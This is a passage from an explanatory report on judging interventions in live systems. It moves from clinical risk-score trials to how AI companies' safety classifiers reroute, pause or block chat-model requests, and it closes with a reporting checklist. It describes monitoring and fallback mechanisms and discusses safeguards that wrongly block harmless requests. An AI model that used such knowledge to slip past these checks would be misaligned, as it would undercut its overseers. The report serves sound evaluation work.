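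However, the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event during the stay. Patients in units with the score also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Early transfers may be how the score saved lives, but the analysis would not count the death of a patient who had already been transferred. This rule could explain part of the reduction in counted deaths, and counting all deaths in each group would show how much.

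In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, an accurate risk score had almost no effect on treatment. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that a machine-learning score predicted death within 31 days with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' own impressions. The researchers randomised 1,303 emergency patients. Doctors who saw the score changed the treatment plan for 1 patient out of 644, and 45 patients died in each group. Doctors saw the score only after making a preliminary plan, which may have reduced its influence.

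Alerts can also speed up treatment without yet being shown to benefit patients. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), machine-learning alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

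Few medical AI products have any such evidence. Researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

### Safety classifiers on chat models

AI companies run safety classifiers on their chat models to detect dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers are meant to catch misuse, so an answer they block may be accurate. Auditors would have to judge whether the answer was harmful rather than whether it was wrong.

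*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, responds to classifier alarms. Classifiers check every request to Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available line. If one raises an alarm about biology or chemistry, the system reruns the request on Opus 5, a less capable model. Requests flagged for offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, and those flagged for trying to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback answer. After a switch, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, an alarm pauses the conversation instead.

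OpenAI responds in similar ways. It says in *Cyber Safety* that it routes high-risk cybersecurity requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. For some requests to newer models, OpenAI either warns users that extra checks will take time and offers a faster model, or withholds the content. It may also temporarily limit access while it reviews an account's activity. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by NeuralTrust, a security company, two of the GPT-5.6 models can pause mid-answer while a second check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

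The figures in these documents mostly measure how often the reaction occurs. OpenAI expects to reroute "a very small portion of traffic". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an updated classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Under the earlier cost rule, a loss L that large justifies rejection even when the chance of harm is tiny, especially if a weaker model can still answer most of the harmless requests.

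We can't work out a classifier's false-alarm rate from an 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose 10,000 requests a day used to trigger the fallback and 1,500 do now. The drop is 85% whether the other 8,500 were all harmless or 10 of them were dangerous. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but the announcement gives no figures for the share of harmful requests stopped, the share of harmless ones still blocked, or the harm prevented.

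DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a partial outside measure of the service lost to safeguards on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't show how much the fallback lowered the pass rate. Anthropic could measure that effect by running both models privately on the diverted tasks, but outside testers cannot use Fable 5 without its classifiers.

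The harm prevented is much harder to measure. If the system refuses to help someone with a dangerous experiment, the company rarely learns whether that person meant harm or found the information elsewhere. The company also cannot responsibly let a random share of such requests through. It can audit both blocked and answered requests, and it can randomly block or answer requests that reviewers have already judged harmless to measure how much useful service is lost. User complaints cannot replace an audit, because a person who wanted a dangerous answer and got one has no reason to complain.

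### What an evaluation report should state

A reader who wants to judge an intervention in a live system needs at least the following:

- The number of outputs, alarms and rejections, the dates they cover, and any change to the model, monitor or threshold during that time.
- The fallback, and which model or action produced each final result. The testing software described in UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, already records which model gave each answer.
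- How reviewers decided whether a rejected output was wrong or harmful, and whether they knew about the alarm.
- The estimated number of missed errors, with the size of the audit and a confidence interval.
- What the team compared the intervention with, and whether it assigned cases at random. If the comparison is paired, the numbers of rescued and spoiled cases.
- Final outcomes, including harm and delay caused by the reaction itself, broken down by site or type of user where the numbers allow.
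- Which results are observations and which depend on expert guesses or a simulator.
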